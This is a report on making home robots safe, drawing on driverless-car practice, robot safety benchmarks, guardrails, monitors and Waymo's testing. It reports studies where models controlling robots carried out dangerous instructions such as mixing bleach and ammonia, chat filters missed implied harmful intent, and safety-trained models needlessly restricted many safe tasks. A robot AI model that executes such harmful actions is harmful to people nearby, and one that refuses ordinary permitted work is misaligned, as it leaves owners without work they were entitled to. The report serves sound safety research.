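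Suppose the robot brings a guest a bowl of peanuts. The arm, the bowl and the guest may be in the same positions whether or not the guest is allergic to them, so positions alone cannot distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one.

If the developer added a variable for the allergy, the state would also need the guest's age, whether the heater is on, what the bottle contains and whether the owner is joking. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely hard to define a state that captures both a scene's physical and semantic sides, and infeasible to list every common-sense constraint. Even the knife rule depends on a semantic judgement. Engineers can measure 50 centimetres precisely, but the robot first has to recognise the blade and the child.

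Hazards are also harder to detect when the harm is delayed. A collision does its damage on contact, but a blanket can lie on a heater for some time before it catches fire. A monitor that checked only for immediate physical danger would miss the hazard when the robot put the blanket down.

Sinha and colleagues describe physical and semantic safety as two ends of a spectrum and do not settle whether one set of methods can cover all of it. For now, a safety case would probably need to define forbidden states for contact, force and distance, and use a different kind of evidence to support the robot's judgement about meaning.

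### Asking models about danger

Some of that evidence comes from tests in which researchers describe a situation to a model and ask about it. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced the best-known of these tests, ASIMOV. The team started with hospital injury reports and pictures of ordinary homes and offices. One AI model proposed a dangerous change to a picture, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. The first model then wrote instructions for the new picture. The model being tested has to classify each instruction as undesirable or not.

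Whether a robot should take an action can depend on the context. Picking up a chainsaw to cut the leg off a table may be right for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table.

The evaluation set contains 2,273 instructions, and people labelled about half of them. Sermanet and colleagues also tested "constitutions", lists of plain-language rules that the developer puts in the model's prompt. With the best constitution, the model agreed with people 84.3 per cent of the time. The 15.7 per cent disagreement rate is not an accident rate, because people differ about what is desirable and many disagreements would not lead to an injury.

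*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) followed with ASIMOV-2.0, which has 319 written injury scenarios, 287 short generated videos and 164 pictures paired with a robot's physical limits. The leading models of September 2025 did well on the written scenarios, picking the most likely injury from four options 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They did worse at judging the consequences of an action, and the best score for judging an action's effect on safety was 74 per cent. They also did worse on video than on text, with a gap of 40 percentage points for GPT-5.

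The tasks with pictures were the hardest. For example, a model might have to point to the objects its robot could lift, given a limit of 20 kilograms. Depending on the model, 38.6 to 75 per cent of answers broke the stated limit. A table-clearing robot would similarly have to judge whether its gripper could hold a full casserole dish. Newer models may well do better, but the result shows why a developer shouldn't rely on a high score for recognising risks in text.

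DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. According to Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026), it tests whether the reasoning model that directs a robot's actions refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. The announcement doesn't give scores. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) adds that the test covers limits on payload and reach, and decisions about whether to stop or continue.

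*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test, comes closer to the choices a home robot has to make. It contains 1,092 tasks with a single image and 540 with a sequence of images, all taken from generated video. The model must choose whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, ask a question or refuse. In the tasks with a sequence, it can also recover from a mistake or call a person. To score on a task, it must choose the right response, identify any danger and propose a workable next step.

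Claude Opus 5.5 did best, scoring 56.1 per cent on single images and 61.5 per cent on sequences. It never agreed to a harmful goal, and in single images it went ahead without a necessary precaution in only 4.6 per cent of relevant cases. Most of its errors were unnecessary restrictions, which it placed on 49.2 per cent of the safe single-image tasks. A robot that relied on it might therefore ask about, or refuse to touch, many ordinary plates.

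Some models also identified a risk but proposed inadequate ways of handling it. In sequences where the task needed precautions, GPT-6 Astra did this in 27.1 per cent of the cases where it had chosen the right response and identified the risk. A language model did most of the grading, but its verdicts agreed with those of human experts more than 90 per cent of the time.

### Watching what robots do

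*From bits to atoms* calls static text tests a useful but limited reference for robots. Sun and colleagues show how limited such tests can be. They wrote five dangerous instructions for a two-armed robot, including one to pour ammonia and bleach into the same cup, and gave them to general-purpose language models rather than vision-language-action models. The models refused 73 per cent of the requests when a user asked for instructions in text. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18 to 25 per cent, depending on how they issued commands.

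Sun and colleagues repeated the test on a physical robot. Six models controlling the gripper's position refused 18 per cent of 612 trials. When three of them controlled the joint angles directly instead, they refused 41 per cent of 252 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none on the physical robot.

Often the model failed to recognise the danger because it had misidentified an object. In other trials it identified every object but missed the consequence of the action. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on the bleach and the ammonia in 21 of 22 trials, and tried to pour in 18 of those 21. In the 174 runs where a model obeyed the instruction to put the compressed-air can on the burner, it never mentioned pressure, fire or explosion, although the same models cite those hazards when someone asks in text.

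There were few tasks, and each had only one wording. One of them, stabbing a baby doll, is arguably not harmful in itself, and about half of the models' refusals before moving were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. *Inspect Robots* (2026) reports 20 trials each of four of these instructions, using six of the same models. Four models refused the doll task most of the time. The paper adds little independent confirmation because it uses the same software and tasks.

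*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language-action models recognise danger. A robot that fails to put a fork in a power socket may have recognised the danger or may be clumsy. To tell which, HazardArena pairs each dangerous task with a safe one that requires the same movement. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the dangerous task is to put it on a cooktop. The full inventory has 51 scenarios, and the main experiment used ten pairs in simulation.

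Chen and colleagues trained four models only on demonstrations of the safe tasks. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also got better at the dangerous twins. By the end, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, completed 36 per cent of the safe tasks and 33 per cent of the dangerous ones. In 61 per cent of the dangerous runs it reached a position where harm was imminent, so it often failed only at the final step.

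The pattern was the same on a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of a baby and the power strip unplugged. Chen and colleagues then trained π0 again with an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approached a dangerous task and withdrew. The table shows the percentage of trials they recorded as completed.

| Task | Safe version, before | Dangerous version, before | Safe version, after | Dangerous version, after |
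|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing an object to a baby | 89 | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| Inserting an object into an outlet | 33 | 25 | 33 | 1 |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37 | 33 | 55 | 0 |
| Mixing cleaners | 29 | 17 | 31 | 1 |
| Discarding valuables | 42 | 41 | 35 | 0 |
| Average | 46.0 | 39.6 | 47.4 | 0.4 |

This is a large improvement, with no loss of average performance on the safe tasks. But two dangerous completions in 500 trials are statistically compatible with a true rate as high as about 1.3 per cent, which would exceed the illustrative knife target of one breach in 1,000 transfers.

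The refusal demonstrations also came from the same kinds of scenario as the test, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody anticipated. In simulation, the remaining failures clustered where the safe and dangerous tasks looked almost identical. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned to recognise surface patterns.

### Harmful reasons for ordinary tasks

In HazardArena, something about the objects or people makes the task dangerous. But a user can also request an ordinary task for a harmful purpose, and then the scene may contain no clue. Karne and Balaji studied this kind of misuse in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (October 2026), using five simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. They kept each task the same and changed only the reason given for it, such as making a dog sick. The user implied the harm in one version,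 stated it as a fact in another, and announced the intention to cause it in the bluntest. A harmless reason of similar length served as the control.

The reason made almost no difference to π0.5, which completed 97.1 per cent of the tasks with harmless reasons and between 95.4 and 96.6 per cent of those with harmful ones. The model can only output movements, so it cannot refuse in words. A second model, OpenVLA-OFT, completed none of its 560 runs with a reason attached, whether harmless or harmful, because the extra sentence stopped it from working. Its failures on tasks with harmful reasons are therefore not evidence that it is safe.

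A developer could put a text filter in front of the robot to block harmful requests. Karne and Balaji tested three filters that other developers had built for chat. All three caught more than 90 per cent of the blunt requests, but at most 6 per cent of those that only implied harm. Human readers recognised the harmful intent in 82 per cent of the implied requests, though they also wrongly judged 10 per cent of the harmless controls to be harmful.

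Most filters stopped more than half of the runs with implied harm only when they were made strict enough to block about 10 per cent of harmless requests. An owner who gave the robot 20 harmless instructions a day would have about two of them rejected.

Karne and Balaji also looked for signs of harmful intent inside the models. A simple statistical classifier separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in the original language and vision-language models, but less well after robot training, especially when the harm was only implied. They caution that the classifier may have relied partly on particular words. The study covers one simulated kitchen and two models, both specially trained for such tasks, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

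### A permitted task set

The closest counterpart to an operational design domain is a permitted task set, which lists the tasks, objects, places and users the developer has cleared the robot for. A set for the kitchen robot might look like this.

| Condition | What the developer clears | How the robot could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Clearing one table and loading one dishwasher | The owner chooses from a fixed menu |
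| Place | A kitchen that the owner has shown to the robot | The robot compares its position with a stored map |
| Objects | Plates, bowls, cups and blunt cutlery | The cameras identify each item, and the robot leaves anything else |
| People | An adult in the room and no child within reach of the arm | Sensors detect people and estimate their distance |
| Surroundings | Good light, a dry floor and the stove off | Cameras and a connection to the stove |

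Limiting the robot to a cleared set of objects, actions and situations greatly reduces the number of cases to test. With 20 types of object, 3 actions and 4 situations, there are 240 single-object cases and 2,280 cases with pairs. At two minutes each, one robot could try every pair case once in 76 hours. Leaving both bleach and ammonia off the list also removes the risk of the robot mixing them, without requiring it to know any chemistry. A fixed menu of commands blocks most misuse by instruction, because the owner can't type in a harmful request, such as one to poison the dog.

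Enforcing the boundary is harder for a robot than for a car. Streets are fixed and can be mapped, but a family can put anything on a table, and the robot has to tell a cup of coffee from a cup of bleach. A model trained on broad data also keeps skills that the developer hasn't cleared, so separate software would have to restrict the commands that reach the model.

Passing a safety test would not settle which tasks a robot is cleared to do. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic checks how a model behaves under test conditions, but not what a specific robot is authorised to do at a specific site.

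Contracts can also limit use, though less reliably. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbids safety-critical uses, including work in areas where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A kitchen with a small child in it arguably qualifies. But such a term only restricts the customer and doesn't help the robot detect that a child has walked in.

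The permitted task set limits the robot's generality the most. An owner who wanted a robot that would do whatever was asked could get an expensive machine that only loads the dishwasher. That tradeoff may be worthwhile for a first product.

### A small domain for each skill

A developer who wants to offer more could give each skill its own domain. The robot might carry plates in any room but pour only cold drinks and wipe surfaces only with water. The developer would add new skills one at a time, each with its own evidence, much as a robotaxi company adds freeways after city streets.

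Clearing skills one at a time preserves more of the robot's usefulness, but the owner has to wait for each skill, and combining skills can create new hazards. Suppose the developer clears one skill that disinfects the sink with bleach and another that washes the floor with an ammonia-based cleaner. Each could be safe in its own domain, but a robot that emptied one bucket into the other could produce toxic gas. With 20 skills, the developer has 190 pairs to check, and more if the order matters.

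Adding a skill can also affect the old ones when the same network performs them all. In the HazardArena experiment, the refusal training raised success at safely discarding a cigarette from 37 to 55 per cent, but success at the safe version of the valuables task fell from 42 to 35 per cent. The developer would have to repeat at least some of the earlier tests after each change, so each new skill would require more testing than the last.

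### Refusing unknown tasks

A developer could let the robot try most things and train it to decline unfamiliar or dangerous requests, rather than list everything it is allowed to do. This is the most attractive option for anyone who wants to sell a general-purpose robot. But it depends on the robot recognising what it doesn't know, and Sinha and colleagues doubt that "unfamiliar" has a clear meaning for a model trained on data from across the internet.

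Refusals reduce a robot's generality less visibly than a short list of permitted tasks does, because the robot nominally accepts a task and then refuses to do it. Cui and colleagues measured this effect when they trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples. On single images, the share of risky tasks that it wrongly approved fell from 64.7 to 7.0 per cent, while the share of safe tasks that it needlessly restricted rose from 1.9 to 17.4 per cent. That trade-off may be worthwhile. On sequences of images, the trained model approved none of the risky tasks but restricted 71.9 per cent of the safe ones, so a robot that behaved this way would be safe mainly because it did so little.

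Asking the owner is a milder response than refusing, but a robot that asks about every second dish saves its owner little or no work in clearing the table. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* sensibly recommends that evaluations report how many clarifying questions a robot asks and how often people have to intervene.

The robot would also have to keep checking for harm as it works. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun. They suspect that the models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A robot clearing a table might uncover a bottle of pills under a napkin only when it is halfway through. By then it may be holding a glass, so the developer also has to decide how it should stop.

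### Releasing the robot in stages

Google DeepMind released its July 2026 robot models in stages, much as Waymo can introduce new software gradually. Parada reports that developers could use the reasoning model through a public platform, while only early-access partners received the models that output movements. The model card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) limits access to trusted testers.

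These partners still have to do much of the safety work themselves. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that the company hasn't tested its models on every make of robot, and that the models' ability to stop when a person comes near is not a guaranteed safety-rated system.

In principle, a robot released in stages can end up just as general, only later. But a robot company learns less from each stage than a robotaxi company does, because months of loading dishes safely are almost no evidence of how the robot will handle a pan of hot oil.

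Small trials also miss rare events. Suppose a new model would cause a particular dangerous mix-up about once every 100 years in each home. A trial in 100 homes lasting 90 days would have about a 78 per cent chance of missing it. In 10,000 homes, it would happen about 100 times a year. A trial without incidents could justify letting the robot load dishwashers in more homes, but the developer should not clear it to handle bleach without other evidence about that hazard.

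## Stopping safely when something goes wrong

Even when a robot does only the tasks it is permitted to do, a motor can fail or a child can be standing in the path of its arm. The robot then has to stop without adding to the danger. Driverless-car companies have worked on this problem for years, with the advantage that a stationary car is usually much less dangerous than a moving one.

### How a driverless car stops

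A minimal risk condition, as SAE defines it, is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when a car can't or shouldn't finish its trip. To reach one, the car first has to detect a problem, such as a failing sensor or fog too thick for its operational design domain. It then chooses a manoeuvre it can still perform, carries it out and stops. With a dirty camera it might drive slowly to a parking space, but with a serious steering fault it might have no better option than braking in its lane. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) says that Waymo uses different responses for different faults.

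The car has to keep working while it stops. At 30 metres per second, or about 67 miles per hour, a car that slows by 3 metres per second every second needs 10 seconds and 150 metres to stop. Waymo therefore duplicates the parts the car needs. Webb and colleagues describe redundant braking and steering actuators, the devices that apply the brakes and turn the wheels. If the main computers fail completely, simpler low-level ones can still brake the car. Waymo (2017) also listed backup power and computing, and thousands of fault checks every second. Waymo (2026) compares its current computer to two independent engines that normally share the work, with one taking over if the other develops a fault.

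Redundancy protects against a part failing. It helps much less when every part works but the car has no clear course of action, or when this happens across a whole fleet at once.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote assistance staff to confirm that they can go, a precaution Waymo introduced early in its deployment. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. However, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited at intersections.

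Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The backlog began at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55.

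The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counts at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually, which fits Waymo's percentage. It also says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is nearly twice the number of Waymo cars in the area, so it probably counted each stop as a separate car. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* blames lost mobile coverage, whereas Waymo blames the backlog. CBS also reports that about 70 people were available at any time to help Waymo's worldwide fleet.

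The stationary cars endangered people. SFCTA reports that they delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. about a car blocking a fire truck, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). City dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes.

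Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that SAE's definition needs a minimum standard for the state the car ends up in. He thinks a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, arguably belongs at Level 3 rather than Level 4. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car independently.

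Waymo product director Chinmay Jain says in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that the company can now alert its whole fleet to a power outage, so cars no longer need to request help at dark traffic lights. But other events can stop many cars at once. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

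Heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in San Francisco after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Mayor Daniel Lurie then asked the state for rules covering major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). In November, several Waymo cars stalled in the city's flooded streets (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026).

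A company with 10,000 home robots could have the same problem if all the robots relied on one remote support centre or one model running in a data centre. A failure there could freeze thousands of robots at once, some of them while holding hot dishes. The developer should test how the robot stops when the internet is down, the lights are off and no human is available to help.

### Robots that fall or freeze

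A car that loses power stays on its wheels, but a two-legged robot falls, because it stands only while its motors keep correcting its balance. A 60-kilogram robot with its centre of mass 90 centimetres above the floor could release about 530 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.9) if it fell flat, as much energy as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from more than five metres. If it toppled like a weight on a stiff leg, it would go from leaning 2 degrees to leaning 30 degrees in about a second, and a small child beside it might not get out of the way. ISO 25785-1 is a standard for robots that have to balance actively.

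Many robot arms have brakes that lock the joints when the power goes off. This keeps the arm from falling on someone, but it may also leave the arm pressing on a person or the gripper holding a hot pan or a knife. The safest response therefore depends on what the table-clearing robot is doing when something goes wrong.

| Moment | If the arm freezes | If the gripper opens | Safest state |
|---|---|---|---|
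| The gripper has just closed on a plate that is still on the table | Nothing happens | The plate stays on the table | Frozen where it is |
| The robot is carrying a hot casserole dish to the counter when the child runs in | The hot dish stays in the air, perhaps within the child's reach | The dish falls and hot food spills | Dish on a heatproof surface out of the child's reach |
| The arm has trapped the adult's hand against the dishwasher rack | The arm keeps pressing on the hand | The arm still presses on the hand | Arm backed away or limp, with no force on the hand |

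A home robot has no single minimal risk condition, because a fixed response that is safe in one of these situations could injure someone in another. With the plate, the robot can stop without any information about its surroundings. With the casserole dish, it has to keep working for several more seconds, like a car on a freeway, so it needs reserve battery power. To free the trapped hand, it has to detect the unexpected resistance and give way.

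The knife rule from the draft safety case has this weakness because the robot would have to freeze if the child came within 50 centimetres, even if the blade were level with the child's face. The developer could change the task so that freezing is always safe, for example by having the robot put the knife in a closed box before carrying it. This may be the easiest solution, but it works only for dangers the developer has foreseen.

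### Physical limits

Some protections work whatever the learned model does. The electronics that drive the motors can cap the arm's speed and force, as Exponent recommends. Halving the speed cuts the energy of an impact by three-quarters. A permanent cap needs no cameras, so it still works when the robot mistakes a child for a chair. But if the robot is allowed to speed up when nobody is near, the protection depends on detecting people.

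A force cap also doesn't account for what the robot is holding. A push of 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram object, may be tolerable from a soft pad of 10 square centimetres. The same push through one square millimetre of knife edge produces 1,000 times the pressure. The cap also has to leave the gripper strong enough to hold a full casserole dish.

A wheeled base prevents most falls. It stays upright without power, and without having to detect people, as long as the robot's centre of mass is above the area between the wheels. The developer still has to limit how far the robot can reach with a heavy load, and the robot still has to detect stairs. Legs would add little for a robot clearing a table on one floor.

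A two-legged robot can make a fall less severe by bending its knees to lower itself first. If it lowers its centre of mass from 90 to 45 centimetres before it topples, it halves the energy of the remaining fall. This requires power and working motors, so a backup battery won't help if a knee has failed. The robot also has to detect where any nearby child is to avoid collapsing in that direction, and it may still be holding an object such as a casserole dish.

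### A simple controller that can take over

Engineers can pair the learned model with a much simpler controller that they have verified mathematically. The model proposes a movement, and a checker calculates where the arm would end up. If the simple controller could still keep the robot out of the forbidden states from there, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. Engineers don't need to understand the learned model to prove that this arrangement works, because the proof concerns only the checker and the simple controller.

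The proof assumes that the robot has the correct position and top speed of everything around it. Suppose a child runs at 2 metres per second and the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect the child and stop. The child covers 60 centimetres before the robot stops, so the robot has to start reacting when the child is at least 1.1 metres away to obey the 50-centimetre rule. If the open dishwasher door hides the child from the cameras, the proof is still valid but doesn't protect the child, because the robot doesn't have the child's position. The simple controller also needs a safe state to put the robot in, and the right one depends on whether the robot is holding a plate, holding a hot dish or trapping a hand.

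NVIDIA argues for extending its Halos safety programme to robots because they share much of their hardware and software with cars. The argument is most convincing for computing, since a robot can switch to a backup processor much as a car does. It is weaker for moving parts, because a humanoid with 30 motors would need 30 more to match Waymo's duplicate steering and brakes, and the extra weight would make its falls more dangerous. Even with shared hardware, developers still have to decide whether a robot in trouble should hold on to a dish or put it down.

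### Guardrails that check plans and movements

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should put safety checks in separate modules outside the robot's main model. Safety training alone can improve the model's usual behaviour, but it doesn't block a dangerous movement when the model makes a mistake. A filter that checks only physical limits can't detect that handing over a knife might be dangerous. A language model that checks plans might detect that danger, but it is too slow to prevent a collision.

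The design has two gates. A decision gate checks the plan before the robot acts, and can reject it or ask the user what they meant. An action gate checks each command before it reaches the motors, and can alter or block it. The main model cannot bypass either gate. A monitoring layer gives both gates risk estimates.

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child approaches. A rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and stop the robot while it was still holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring layer instead sets a minimum distance that the action gate can enforce, such as 1 metre for a hot object rather than the 0.3 metres used for an ordinary collision risk. The robot slows down, goes around the child and puts the pan down farther away. The decision gate intervenes only if the action gate can't maintain that distance.

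This is a good answer to the casserole problem, provided that the robot recognises the child and knows the dish is hot. But Kim and colleagues only argue for the design and do not test it. They argue convincingly that each simpler approach leaves a gap, but less convincingly that the two gates together would close it. They acknowledge that a large model may be slow to check a plan, so the action gate may have to act cautiously until the check is done.

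A guardrail built on a foundation model may fail in the same cases as the model it checks, because the two may have learned from similar data. Suppose the robot's model misses a danger once in every 1,000 tasks and the guardrail misses 1 danger in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same danger once in 100,000 tasks. If the guardrail misses half of the dangers that the robot's model misses, that rises to once in 2,000 tasks.

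### Can a vision-language model warn in time?

In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitor on 25 recordings of mobile robots moving around people and obstacles, with 34,912 labelled frames. Three open models, Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision, classified each moment as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The team varied the number of past images and whether the model also received data on the robot's motion and distance from obstacles, which made 96 configurations in all.

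No configuration recognised more than 1.06 per cent of the unsafe frames. The best overall accuracy was 73.4 per cent, but 71.6 per cent of the frames were safe, so a monitor that labelled every frame safe would have been almost as accurate. Farooq and colleagues suggest that blur or blocked views during a near-collision might have made the unsafe frames hard to classify.

The models did better at warning in advance. For this test, the team counted an answer of "potentially unsafe" as a warning and calculated how early it had to come:

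*required time = reaction time + braking time + safety margin*

The braking time is the robot's speed divided by its deceleration, so a robot moving at 1 metre per second that slows by 2 metres per second every second needs half a second to brake. If reaction time and the safety margin are also half a second each, the warning has to come at least 1.5 seconds ahead. Farooq and colleagues also rejected warnings that came too early, allowing between 1 and 5 extra seconds. The table shows two InternVL configurations with the 5-second allowance.

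| Result for 86 unsafe events | Most well-timed warnings | Most events with any warning |
|---|---|---|
| Well timed | 19 | 18 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 |
| Missed | 7 | 2 |

The second configuration gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events. But it classified only 54 per cent of frames correctly, well below the score it would have got by always answering "safe", so it may have caught so many events partly because it warned very often. A kitchen robot that stopped at every such warning might stop too often to finish clearing a table.

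The study used recordings, so the warnings couldn't change what the robots did. The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters and no special training for the task, and larger or specially trained ones might do much better. None of the robots handled objects. A robot carrying a casserole dish would need time to put the dish down as well as brake, so a useful warning would have to come several seconds earlier.

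### How much does the monitor have to understand?

The main objection to guardrails for a generalist robot is that the monitor must detect hazards in any task the robot might perform. If the owner can ask for anything, those hazards include allergies, chemicals, hot oil and whatever else the next task involves. A developer with a model capable of this could presumably use it to control the robot in the first place.

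The objection is serious, but it doesn't make monitors useless. Judging whether a plan is dangerous may be easier than carrying out the task, and the monitor can be dedicated to detecting danger while the main model handles the task. The results from Sun and colleagues give this some support, because their models named hazards in text that they overlooked when controlling a robot. A separate monitor might catch some of these hazards. It would help less in the trials where the model misidentified an object, because a monitor using the same camera might make the same mistake.

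A developer can also simplify what the monitor has to do by limiting the robot's permitted tasks. If the robot handles only 20 types of dish and blunt cutlery, the monitor has to recognise those types and stop the robot from picking up anything else, though it still has to detect the child.

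## Testing before release

Before a robot enters anyone's home, a developer who has limited its tasks and added a monitor still has to show that the limits and the monitor work together. Waymo faces the same problem with every software release. Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony* that the company combines simulation, closed-course tests and real-world driving. Waymo has published most about its collision-avoidance tests, which form one of its twelve readiness criteria.

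### How Waymo tested collision avoidance in 2022

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its software before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests covered emergencies that someone else causes, such as a driver running a red light, while the Waymo car is working normally.

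Engineers first built a library of scenarios by combining road users, positions, manoeuvres and road features from a fixed vocabulary. They removed combinations that could not occur in the operational design domain or could not lead to a conflict, then checked the list against national crash databases. Police reports contain little detail about the seconds before a crash, so the team also used video and sensor recordings of crashes and near-crashes involving human drivers.

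Waymo's driving data showed how the new cities differed from suburban Chandler, Arizona, where the company already ran a service. For example, scenes with more than 20 pedestrians in a 10-second period were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler. The team therefore added scenarios in which someone steps out of a crowd into the car's path.

Staff acted out most scenarios on a closed track to collect realistic sensor data, using mannequins where people would have been in danger. Engineers could later change the recorded speeds and positions to make a conflict more urgent. They generated artificial sensor data for scenarios too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail. They then ran every scenario in simulation with the same perception, prediction and planning software the cars use.

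The pass mark came from a model called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger when it develops. The model's response time depends on how quickly the surprising event unfolds, a relationship that researchers estimated by fitting a straight line to data on human drivers. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the line, which shortens the model's response time. It uses a stricter setting for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. At 25 miles per hour, reacting 0.2 seconds sooner shortens the stopping distance by about 2.2 metres, which could be enough to avoid a crash.

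The simulation runs braking, swerving left and swerving right, and gives the model driver the best of the three outcomes, whereas a real driver has to choose one. No real driver is always this attentive either, so the standard is higher than average human driving. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond with the model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent.

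The team counted collisions and "serious injury events", which are crashes where the estimated chance of a serious injury exceeds 5 per cent for crashes between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for child pedestrians, and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The car had to do at least as well as the model on both measures in each of 35 groups of similar scenarios. It also had to match the model across all the vehicle scenarios and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists.

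The evaluation contained more than 13,000 scenarios, and the software met both criteria. Kusano and colleagues, who all worked for Waymo, do not report by what margin.

### Checking the simulator and the library

A robot developer could learn more from how Waymo checked its simulated tests than from the software passing them. Before each new driverless service began, staff repeated about 70 of the simulated scenarios on a track using the same software. The car stayed in automated mode even if it was about to hit a soft mannequin. Waymo required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests. In most runs, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real car, as it would be if it braked later. These requirements made any simulator errors more likely to count against the software.

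Waymo also checked the library for gaps. Staff reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver had taken control. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in ways the team hadn't anticipated. Waymo added the missing scenarios. Waymo had more than ten years of road data, so a robot company's first list of kitchen emergencies will probably have larger gaps.

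### What Waymo has changed since

In June, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD ("Reference Driver"), a reference model it now uses to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. ReD uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience that people act to minimise surprise. According to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, ReD simulates how a careful driver's beliefs change as a situation develops and how the driver handles uncertainty about other people's intentions.

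Outsiders can study the method in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, Nature Communications, 2026), but Waymo helped set the standard that its own cars must meet. The preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), discloses that Waymo employed four of its authors and funded part of the work at Delft University of Technology.

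In February, Waymo (2026) announced a new model for its simulator, the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. The Waymo World Model produces matching camera images and lidar data (distance measurements made with lasers), and it can generate events that the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Engineers can also replay a recorded drive with a different action, for example to find out whether a car that yielded could safely have kept going.

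The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Philip Koopman adds that even the best simulators can't anticipate every random hazard. The rarest scenes are also hard to check. A simulated tornado is good evidence only if the generated lidar data resemble what a real sensor would record, and Waymo probably has few tornado recordings to compare against.

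Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the simulator fits into a cycle of testing and improvement. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in records of driverless trips. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them and tests the retrained software in simulation before the usual safety review.

Waymo's driving software, simulator and Critic all derive from one foundation model. Sharing a model saves work, but all three could contain the same error. If the foundation model misrepresented how cyclists ride in snow, the simulator might generate unrealistic cyclists and the Critic might rate the car's response to them as good. Waymo's driverless mileage provides an independent check that a new robot company would lack. Waymo says no amount of simulation can replace that mileage.

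### Why simulation suits driving

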